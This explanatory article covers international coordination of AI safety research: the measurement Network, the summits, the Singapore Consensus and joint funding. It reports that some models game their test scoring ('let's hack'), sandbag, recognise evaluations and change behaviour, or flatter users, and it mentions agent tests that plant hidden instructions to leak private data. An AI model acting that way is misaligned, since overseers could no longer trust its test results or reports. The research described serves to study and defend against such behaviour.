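# International coordination of research on AI safety, security and trust: shared priorities, forms of cooperation and their limits

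## What is coordinated, by whom, and in what forms

In international coordination of AI safety research, governments and scientists in different countries agree on what to study about the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI systems, and then divide the work or do it jointly. The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first national institutes for this purpose in November 2023, and most arrangements connecting such institutes date from 2024 or later.

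In July 2026, ten government-backed bodies published common guidance on testing large language models, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots. The bodies come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and together they form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the Network). Their document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that software grades automatically. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and the same grader, since otherwise a difference between two models' scores may only reflect a difference in grading. They may obtain the answers in different ways, depending on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to look for prompts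 that suit that model, a search known as elicitation, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about the model's limits.

Although any of the ten could have written such a manual, none could alone produce a result that a ministry in another country would accept as comparable with its own. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives comparability as a main reason for agreeing the guidance together. Members also contribute language skills and local knowledge. For an earlier joint test, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Japan's institute translated a set of safety questions into ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists ten fraud tasks that Kenya's institute wrote for a later one. A larger country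 can pay for translation, but it will find it harder to judge whether an answer in Kiswahili would help someone commit fraud in Nairobi. Access to models is also uneven, and *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argued that sharing results would keep institutes informed even if only some of them could test a given model. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), expected members to save money and staff time by not duplicating research, but warned that collaboration itself uses up both.

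### Four areas of research

Much of the work is fundamental research, meaning research intended to produce general knowledge and be published. The term has a narrower meaning in US export law. This research falls into four areas.

Robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended despite unusual inputs, attacks, or changes of language or setting. A typical question is whether a model that refuses to help with a scam in English also refuses in Telugu. Information integrity means that people can tell where information comes from and whether it is authentic and accurate. Researchers might test, for example, whether a hidden mark in an AI-generated image survives cropping and reposting. Privacy research looks for ways to learn from personal records without exposing the people they describe. One question is whether hospitals in two countries can train a diagnostic model together if neither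 may see the other's patient records.

Trustworthy AI is the widest area and partly contains the other three. It means AI that people have good evidence to regard as safe, reliable, secure, fair and respectful of privacy. Researchers in this area therefore tend to ask what evidence is needed, such as what a tax office would need to see before it let a model answer taxpayers. A single experiment may belong to several areas. For example, some of the tasks that Seah and colleagues describe test both robustness and privacy by giving an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a job) a harmless request and a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

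Governments do not all mean the same thing by "safety", "security" and "trust". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) placed particular safety risks at the "frontier", among the most capable general-purpose models, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. CSIS noted that others also include less advanced systems in AI safety, and that people disagree over whether it covers ethics and bias. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, used the wider sense at a New Delhi panel whose proceedings appear in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The immediate risks he named were online fraud, scams and deepfakes, none of which requires a frontier model.

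"Security" can mean protecting a system from attackers or protecting a country from people who misuse one. The word has become more common in official names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute and the French one is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, while Canada and Singapore have kept "Safety". The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the national standards agency NIST, and NIST (2026) described its aims in the Network as advocating US interests and "gold-standard measurement science". The term "measurement" may appeal partly because people can use it without committing to one sense of safety.

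"Trust" mostly comes up in connection with adoption. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, held that safety promotes trust and trust promotes adoption, and Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, made much the same point in New Delhi. Trust in this sense is a public attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. People may trust a system that does not deserve it, so a survey of public confidence cannot replace a test of the system. Differences in vocabulary also cause practical problems. A joint call for proposals on "AI safety" could attract work on biological weapons from one country and on telephone scams from another, so partners have to agree on the scope first.

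### Who takes part

Research funding agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, decide which projects receive public money, so they can steer a field without doing research in it. Universities do much of the research, and their staff often cooperate across borders for reasons that have little to do with diplomacy, for instance because a colleague abroad has the right expertise.

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, study their risks and write guidance. CSIS remarked that it is unusual for a single public body to do all three. Some institutes draw on older institutions. For the multilingual test to which Japan contributed translations, Australia relied on researchers from Data61, the digital research arm of its national science agency (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

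AI companies control the most advanced models, so an institute that wants to examine one before release generally needs the developer's consent. Governments recognised this early, and at the session behind the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders discussed how states and developers should work together on tests. Ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI.

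International bodies supply common definitions and a place to file information. Fifty countries adhere to the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and by February 2026 the OECD had received reports from 25 organisations in nine countries under the G7's code of conduct for developers. Southeast Asian states set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network during Malaysia's chairmanship in 2025. Conveners bring the other participants together and need not be large AI powers. Singapore, the clearest example, has led or co-led joint tests and hosted the scientists who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared research priorities. The United Kingdom took on the role of Network coordinator for 2026.

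Heads of government and ministers take part mainly through a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the statement of intent from which the Network grew; the text is in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with 61 signatories, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not (DW, 2025). In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China were again both among the signatories, as 88 countries and organisations endorsed what Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*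 (2026) called a nonbinding agreement. Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

### From shared agendas to shared facilities

Signing a statement at a summit differs from running a joint experiment, and it helps to have separate words for them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them separately, in parallel, and "collaboration" when they pursue the goals jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have not settled on how to use these terms.

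Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. Signing it involved no joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the US and UK institutes, in which both teams worked on the same task.

The distinction between coordination and collaboration works better for particular activities than for whole organisations or agreements, which can involve both. The ministers' coordinating document from Seoul also included a plan for their institutes to collaborate by sharing evaluation datasets. The Network's ten members wrote its July 2026 guidance together, but each evaluator will apply it separately.

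The table sets out the main forms from the loosest to the tightest, with what each partner has to give up or give away.

| Form | What partners do | What they must hand over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared agendas | Agree which questions matter, then work on them separately | Views | The New Delhi Declaration |
| Shared methods | Agree how to run and score tests | Methods, including scoring rules and software | The Network's guidance of July 2026 |
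| Joint tests | Test the same models with common tasks | Data, such as tasks and translations; model access, from at least one partner | The Network's test of AI agents |
| Joint funding | Pay for research from linked or pooled budgets | Money, and sole control over how to spend it | A common fund for the Network, which Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested |
| Shared facilities | Build and run one installation | Money over many years, and a share of control over the installation | ITER, the international fusion reactor project |

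These forms are ordered by how much commitment they require, but more commitment does not always mean more sensitivity. A joint fund may commit budgets for years without the funders learning anything about one another's models, while a joint test lasting a few weeks can expose how a model works or where it fails. Shared facilities are rare because they are slow and expensive, not because they are sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER as a case of rivals pooling costs that none would bear alone, but add that it is nine years behind schedule and that private firms are on course to overtake it. The Seoul signatories listed "shared technical resources" only among the steps they might take.

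A partner that contributes something does not necessarily gain control in return. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every member's role in the Network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes that led the tests also ran the models. Canada and Kenya supplied language expertise and analysis, but no document shows either country running a model in any of the tests. The records do not show whether they chose that role or had no alternative.

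### Safety knowledge as a public good

The usual economic case for cooperation is that safety knowledge resembles a public good. A good is public when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for detecting models that leak passwords comes close to meeting this definition. Laboratories in any country can use it the next day, but whoever funded the research bears the cost.

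Suppose the research costs 10 million dollars and is worth 2 million to each of ten countries. No country will spend 10 million to gain 2 million, although the ten together would gain 20 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays 1 million and has a net gain of 1 million. But each would gain more if the other nine paid, and if enough countries wait for the others to pay, the research never happens. In general, this problem arises when *n* countries each gain *b* from research costing *c*, and *b* < *c* < *nb*.

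The argument gives states a good reason to agree on who pays, but they may still not share what they know. The example assumes that one country's use of the method leaves others no worse off, which is often false between competitors. Adan, Guest and Araujo pointed out that an institute may withhold its elicitation techniques because a rival state could use them to build more powerful systems, or because companies in its own country would lose an advantage. A company may also be less willing to grant access if it expects the results to be passed on. Knowledge that can be kept secret becomes a public good only when it is published, and its holder decides whether to publish it.

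States sometimes share safety technology with rivals, and the public-good argument only partly explains why. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both sides clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. They also list cases in which rivals cooperate because no single state can manage a risk, because they want to avoid misreading each other, or because a project costs more than any one of them can afford, though only this last reason directly addresses the problem of who pays.

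For AI the first circumstance is common, since a dangerous system in one country can do harm in another. The second varies widely with the kind of knowledge. Adan, Guest and Araujo counted as low-risk how a country set up its institute, which models to test, the software for running tests, and what counts as an AI incident. The Network's progress largely fits that list. Its first guidance covers ready-made tests and leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards. NAAIMES explains this choice differently, saying that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, so the fit may be partly accidental. After their meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members still listed what to share as an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By July 2026 the Canadian institute had proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about aims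 and methods, but withhold datasets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats and what they learn about defeating safeguards.

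## How a shared list of research priorities is drawn up

Partners need some agreement on which research matters before they can divide it among themselves. For AI safety, the best-known attempt at a written agreement is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists, companies and officials from several countries draw up together. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) produced the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, around a conference in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) revised it after a second meeting in May and is dated July 2026. Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. They exclude research on AI policy, and the 2026 edition also excludes narrow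 systems such as self-driving cars.

### From source documents to a final text

The drafters began with existing lists. Their main source in 2025 was the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They also used thirteen other documents that set research priorities: three from the companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two from government bodies (the UK institute and the US standards agency NIST), and eight from individual groups of researchers.

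A planning committee of eight academics working in Canada, China, Singapore and the United States turned this material into a consultation draft. The committee sent the draft to all conference participants, who commented on it in writing and in person. After several rounds of revision, the text was meant to contain only points on which a wide range of researchers agreed.

The 2026 edition started from the 2025 text and followed much the same procedure, with a larger steering committee. All eight original members stayed and six more joined. The new members include Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, Chris Meserole of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, and Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency that supplied much of the secretariat. The committee is therefore no longer purely academic.

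| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Areas of research | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, and societal resilience |
| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents |

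This procedure gives whoever writes the first draft a good deal of influence, because most participants react to a complete text. It probably also lengthens the list, since participants who work on watermarks, for example, have a reason to propose a paragraph on them but little reason to argue for removing a colleague's field. Neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote or a rule for settling disagreements. Disagreements over terminology got more attention. Song and colleagues noted that researchers define terms differently, so they fixed the meaning of each key term for their own document, without claiming that their definitions were better than others.

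### A survey of evidence and a list of proposals

The International AI Safety Report surveys what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The Singapore Consensus proposes what they should study next, though the two share some contributors and much of their subject matter. Bengio and colleagues present the Consensus as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Safety Report, and for each of its main areas it refers readers to the matching chapter there.

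For example, the 2026 Safety Report records that some advanced models can recognise when someone is testing them and then behave differently. The Consensus takes this as given and lists research tasks that follow from it, such as removing the cues that let models recognise a test and designing tests that are harder to game.

The Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early against a risk, the measures may prove unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may neglect the risk until it has done harm. A research agenda is one way to resolve this, because it leads to evidence sooner. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend methods from nuclear safety and aviation for analysing accidents that have not yet happened, and note that few people use them for AI.

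The Safety Report has government backing that the Consensus lacks. Song and colleagues reported 33 governments backing it in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report 29 national governments in 2026. The later figure may be lower only because it is limited to national governments.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and sits on the committee for the Consensus. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus, has also worked on the Safety Report. Because of this overlap, when the Consensus treats a risk as serious and cites the Safety Report for it, the two documents are not independent opinions.

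### The four areas

The list follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another lets through. One risk, for example, is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Under risk assessment, researchers would measure how much the model helps. Under development, they would look for ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Under control, they would work on filters that block questions about weapons while the model is running. Under societal resilience, they would study how suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, so that a person who got past every other measure still could not obtain the material.

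Risk assessment means estimating how severe and how likely a harm is. Developers use the result to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold that requires them to act, for example by delaying its release. The tools include benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, audits by outsiders, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. If novices plan a cyberattack no better with the model than with a search engine, the model has given them little uplift, even if its answers appear knowledgeable.

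Development covers everything before release, and the Consensus divides it up as a safety engineer would. Specification defines what the system should do, validation checks that this definition meets people's needs, and verification checks that the finished system conforms to it. A system can pass verification and still fail its users. A chatbot trained to produce answers that users approve of may learn to flatter them, which meets the specification but isn't what anyone wanted. Bengio and colleagues also cite a system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems.

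Some proposals under development aim to build systems that are less powerful than they could be. Bengio and colleagues distinguish autonomy, generality and intelligence, and hold that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Researchers could therefore reduce risk by leaving out one of the three properties when a task does not need it.

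Control means monitoring a system while it is running and intervening when it misbehaves. It includes ordinary monitoring, which borrows from cybersecurity and content moderation, and methods for the harder case of a very capable system that might try to evade its monitors.

Societal resilience means limiting the damage when the other layers fail. It covers tracking how AI is spreading and what people use it for, responding to incidents, repairing vulnerable software quickly, and identifying AI agents so that investigators can trace what they did. In 2025 resilience was the last of three topics listed under "control". Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased during the year, which showed that prevention alone was not enough. Open-weight models strengthen the case, since nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.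 The change may also allow more countries to contribute, because a country without access to the most advanced models can do little to make them safer but can study how its own hospitals or power companies would cope with an attack.

The companion report of 2026 applies similar thinking to AI agents. Its ten principles include least privilege, interruptibility and traceable identity. Under least privilege, an agent that books flights would have access to a calendar and a payment card but not to the rest of its user's files. Bengio and colleagues say that some of the principles are supported by much stronger evidence than others, and that systems of many interacting agents remain an open research problem.

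### The leading priorities of 2026

From this long list the 2026 edition picks out three priorities as critical in light of the past year.

Bengio and colleagues begin with misuse. They report that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks in biology and chemistry, and that new cyber capabilities raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Finding more vulnerabilities is good if defenders find them first, so the proposed research favours tools for defence and fast repair. They also cite the Internet Watch Foundation's estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large usually means the starting number was small, so it is a better measure of how fast the problem is growing than of its size. UNICEF's figure gives a better idea of the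 size, with 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosing that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

In some areas, the main obstacle is not a lack of research. For child abuse imagery, the 2026 edition describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting common standards adopted.

The next priority is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. Some developers of closed models have recently placed their systems in a "high" risk category for cyber or biological misuse and added safeguards. If the estimate is right, comparable open-weight models will follow within about a year, and users will be able to remove any safeguards they have.

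The most promising remedy so far is to remove dangerous material before training. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, cited in the 2026 edition, a model trained on data from which text on biological hazards had been removed was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as models treated with other methods after training. It is unclear which capabilities filtering works for. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" something have been less successful. Even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining, so someone determined to undo them can do so with little effort.

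The remaining priority concerns models that recognise tests or resist oversight. Evaluators rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Because Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was probably being tested, the evaluation company Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers now also use AI systems to run safety tests and to supervise other AI systems. People may struggle to check that supervision, and the 2026 edition calls for research on how to verify it.

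These priorities affect one another. If a model can detect that it is being tested, uplift studies and benchmarks may understate its potential for misuse, and a developer who relies on them could release its parameters in the mistaken belief that this is safe. Evaluation may therefore deserve attention first, although the 2026 edition does not rank the three.

### Where the evidence is thin

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that present tests can show that a model does something harmful but cannot show that it is harmless. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect how strongly GPT-4o had come to flatter users, and after release the model affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In a public competition the same year, participants found more than 60,000 ways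 past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. The 2026 edition concludes that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability.

Techniques that might give stronger assurance are not ready. Mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, like those engineers seek for jet engines and reactors, are not yet practical for the most advanced models. Interpretability research tries to understand a model from its internal workings. Some developers already use it in safety testing, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the new techniques do better than simpler ones.

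Even less is known about effects on society. The 2026 edition calls forecasting of these effects "greatly under-emphasized" in current research, partly because the consequences are diffuse. In one encouraging example, Dai and colleagues used only public posts to show that discussion of emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on Reddit nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it.

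There is also a gap between what researchers know and what companies do. Bengio and colleagues think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They accept that this limits what any research agenda can achieve, because better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

### Robustness, information integrity and privacy

Of these three areas, robustness gets by far the most coverage. It has its own section on resisting attacks and comes up again under red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and open-weight models. Most of this coverage concerns malicious users. Robustness to a change of language, which the Network has tested, gets much less. The 2026 edition has a single line calling for safety benchmarks in many languages, and it mentions that filters for training data have to handle multilingual text.

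The list has no section on information integrity but covers parts of it in several places. A section on truthfulness and honesty covers false statements by models, while watermarks, detection tools and content labels come under the monitoring of AI's spread through society. Misinformation and polarisation are among the effects that field studies should measure. For policymakers, the 2026 edition also regroups its proposals under seven headings, from cyber misuse to loss of control. None is about elections or false information, and deepfakes appear mainly as a form of sexual abuse.

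Privacy receives the least attention. It has no heading of its own, and the related methods that do appear mostly protect companies. One proposal is for evaluations in which the tester cannot see a model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests are run. Another would use special hardware to prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents. Similar techniques might let hospitals study patient records that they are not allowed to exchange, but the Consensus does not recommend them for that purpose. A funder who treated it as a complete account of trustworthy AI would therefore pay for a lot of work on attacks and very little on personal data.

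### How much agreement the word "consensus" implies

Contributors to both editions express their own views, and Bengio and colleagues state that these do not necessarily reflect the views of their employers. If the list includes a member of a government institute, that person took part, but the government did not necessarily accept the result.

With that reservation, the public bodies involved in 2026 included the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, Singapore's IMDA, India's IT ministry and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. A contributor from Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, also took part. Nobody from the US institute is on the list for 2025 or 2026. This absence is unexplained and need not reflect a policy, since the Australian, Canadian and Kenyan members of the Network are also missing from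 the 2026 list. American views are well represented in other ways. NIST's priorities were among the sources in 2025, and researchers from American universities contributed in 2026, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

The list gives no cost estimates and no ranking beyond the three priorities highlighted in the summary. This makes agreement easier, because a researcher can endorse several dozen topics without accepting that any of them should lose money to another. A funding agency with a fixed budget has to choose which topics lose money. Nobody loses a grant by signing the text, because it does not bind any funder.

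The agreement is more informative where the text criticizes work that many in the field do. Besides their doubts about interpretability, Bengio and colleagues warn that scalable oversight, in which weaker systems help people supervise stronger ones, is not uniquely valuable for safety. It could even make matters worse if developers used it to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. They also caution against "safetywashing", or presenting research as safety work when it has no net safety benefit. It is harder to get a hundred reviewers to accept such criticisms than a call for further study, and the criticisms give funders some help in deciding what not to fund.

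On the Singapore Conference on AI's page about *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers call the list a living document that should give policymakers and scientists a basis for discussion and encourage research across borders. IMDA officials go further in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the 2025 edition for the OECD's website. They call it a "globally aligned research roadmap" and a common language that would help regional groups such as ASEAN coordinate research and regulation. They also expect it to draw universities into advanced safety research.

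The claim about a common language is the easiest to accept. The 2025 and 2026 editions define their core terms in the same way, and a ministry in Jakarta can use them without having attended either meeting. "Roadmap" is too strong a word for the document, since a roadmap would have to show who is working on what and in which order. The Consensus has no record of existing projects, so a funder can learn from it that a topic matters but not whether three other countries are already funding it.

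### National agendas

National governments set their own research priorities, and the largest recent sums have gone to using AI to speed up science rather than to research on its safety. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research under a programme called the Genesis Mission, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Japan became the programme's first foreign partner. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* names Japan's science and industry ministries as the other parties.

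The table sets these programmes beside the policies of other governments that bear on the shared list.

| Government | Direction of money or policy | Relation to the Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Over $5 billion for AI-driven science | NIST's priorities were a source in 2025; nobody from the US institute contributed. Federal cuts to research on misinformation leave a gap in information integrity |
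| Japan | A $1 billion partnership with the United States on AI for science | Staff of its AI Safety Institute contributed to both editions; the partnership has a different purpose |
| United Kingdom | Research priorities published by its own institute | Those priorities were a source in 2025; institute staff contributed to both editions |
| European Union | The AI Act, which requires some developers to assess risks | The law creates demand for work on risk assessment but does not itself pay for research; AI Office staff contributed to both editions |
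| China | Governance of AI agents, which the 2026 companion report discusses | Researchers contributed to both editions, and a government-linked academy to the second |
| Singapore | Regional guides on AI governance, and tests of models for Southeast Asian languages and values | Organised both meetings; its attention to regional languages goes beyond what the list says about them |

The sums for the United States and Japan show where political attention lies, but they are not safety budgets and so do not show how much either country spends on the topics in the Consensus. *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026) reports that the US administration has withdrawn money from research on misinformation, climate science, gender and vaccine hesitancy. Misinformation, which the shared list already treats thinly, has therefore also lost support from a major funder.

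### The Kyoto Vision

In early October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Germany, Italy and Indonesia, endorsed a common statement about research, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) summarises its aims as using "Super Intelligence" to speed up discovery, giving researchers more access to advanced computing, and trying new ways of funding science. *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) counts seven European countries among the endorsers and points out that the declaration drops the term AI.

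Very little of the 17 countries' statement concerns safety or trust. *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (Daws, 2026) lists integrity as a theme alongside data access and computing, but in a statement about science this probably means the integrity of research, not of public information. Curry's account adds support for new institutions, for young scientists and for the "thoughtful integration" of AI into scientific work. These themes barely touch on the concerns of the Singapore Consensus, and the word "thoughtful" comes about the closest.

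The statement fits on one page, and Curry finds no specific commitments in it. He is more worried by the longer US policy paper it draws on, *Science: A New Golden Age*, which he describes as openly nationalistic and lacking any mention of what science gains from international collaboration. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, questioned the reference to new institutional models and wanted scientific principles to guide funding ahead of political ones. Curry thought this reply "a bit tin-eared", because governments have a legitimate say in how public research money is spent.

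The United States has since added to its national programme with an effort launched on 8 October at a summit named after the policy paper. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026) presents this effort as the largest of its kind in decades.

Safety returned to the diplomatic agenda a month later with the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November. The declaration commits its supporters to a shared interest in safe, secure and widely available AI. It says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is also the reasoning behind the Singapore Consensus. Its stated aim is to lay the foundations for safe adoption, and it credits policymakers, researchers and AI companies with preparing the ground for concrete cooperation.

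## How countries pay for research together

Even when governments agree on research priorities, most pay only their own researchers. When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, invited joint proposals on responsible AI, CSIRO offered to cover only the costs of each team's Australian members. British and Japanese agencies ran a similar call on human-centred AI, and UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, excluded applicants based outside the two countries.

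### Why the money usually stays at home

The reason is partly political, because parliaments vote research budgets largely to strengthen their own universities and industries, and a minister who sends the money abroad has to explain why. It is also partly legal, because a funder can audit a university in its own country and take it to court if necessary, and both are harder abroad. The standard grant agreement from DSIT, the ministry that funded Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, illustrates the supervision involved. Recipients report every month and can claim money only for work they have already delivered and paid for. They have to repay the money if the ministry asks for it back, even if they have passed some of it on to partners.

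Agreements are easier to reach when each country funds only its own researchers, because neither side subsidises the other. But a country can join only if it has an agency with money to contribute. For example, a Kenyan team with good ideas about detecting fraud in Kiswahili would get no money from a US–Australian call, even if its work might be useful to both countries.

There are exceptions. UKRI has a "Money Follows Cooperation" agreement with Norway's research council, under which a British grant can normally include a project co-leader in Norway, although the call with Japan did not allow this. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers researchers worldwide up to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants* page. Britain alone makes the decisions and pays, so foreign researchers' governments are not involved.

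The table compares five ways for governments to share the cost of research.

| Design | Who chooses the projects | Who pays | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national grants | Each agency, after exchanging information | Each agency, for its own researchers | Usually the grantees, under national terms |
| Joint call with a lead agency | Both agencies, after a review by one of them | Each agency, for its own researchers | Usually the grantees, who agree how to divide them |
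| Pooled fund | A common panel, though funders may add criteria | The partners, sometimes under separate contracts | The grantee, with a licence for the fund |
| Associate membership of another bloc's programme | The bloc, with outside reviewers | A common budget to which the associate contributes | The organisation that produces them |
| Shared facility | A council of member states | The members, in cash or equipment | Depends on the founding agreement |

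### Parallel grants and joint calls

Parallel grants need the least joint administration. In one scheme, NSF offered up to $500,000 extra to US research centres that already held its grants, for work with counterparts in the UK. NSF and UKRI planned to share applicants' names, projects and budgets so that they could coordinate their decisions.

Without such coordination, two agencies must each approve a joint project separately. Suppose each agency funds one proposal in five. If their reviewers judged independently, a joint project would pass both reviews only one time in 25. Reviewers in different countries probably agree more often than independent judgment would predict, so the real chance is higher, but it cannot exceed one in five. The agencies may also decide at different times, so one half of a team may have its money months before the other half has an answer.

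A lead-agency agreement removes the need for a second review of a joint proposal. UKRI (2023) gave three reasons for its arrangement with NSF: researchers struggled to find the right agency abroad, one country might approve a project that the other rejected, and the agencies worked to different timetables. According to NSF, a US–British team now sends one proposal to one of the two agencies, which organises the review. Both agencies use the result to decide jointly, and each pays its own country's researchers. The other agency has to trust reviewers it did not choose, which is easier between countries with similar standards. According to UKRI's *International agreements*, the arrangement covers NSF's division for the foundations of computing and communication, so a theoretical project on robustness could qualify.

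The call by NSF and CSIRO worked similarly. Australian researchers first checked with CSIRO that their project served one of its "Missions", the large national problems it focuses on. They then applied to NSF together with their US partners. CSIRO would pay an Australian team up to A$850,000 for a larger project or A$425,000 for a smaller one, over no more than three years.

Three teams won grants, according to the Australian Minister for Industry and Science's *Responsible AI to tackle pandemics, drought and emissions*. NSF put the American share at $1.8 million and the Australian share at $2.3 million. The second figure must be in Australian dollars, because three grants at the maximum would total only A$2.55 million. NSF has since archived its call, *Announcing Collaboration Opportunities in Responsible and Equitable AI*.

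The winning projects deal with pandemics, drought and harmful emissions. CSIRO's Missions probably strongly influenced the choice of subjects, though NSF also expected the projects to contribute to ethical frameworks for AI. A joint call can fund only work that both agencies want, which may include little research on AI safety. NSF's standing programme on security, privacy and trust in cyberspace is closer to the subject, and NSF lists it among the programmes that support collaboration between US and German researchers.

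### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project is the closest thing to a common fund for AI safety. It pays for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. At its launch in July 2025, the UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture capital for start-ups. The fund began with just over £15 million. It reached £27 million in February 2026, when British ministers announced new partners at the New Delhi summit, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

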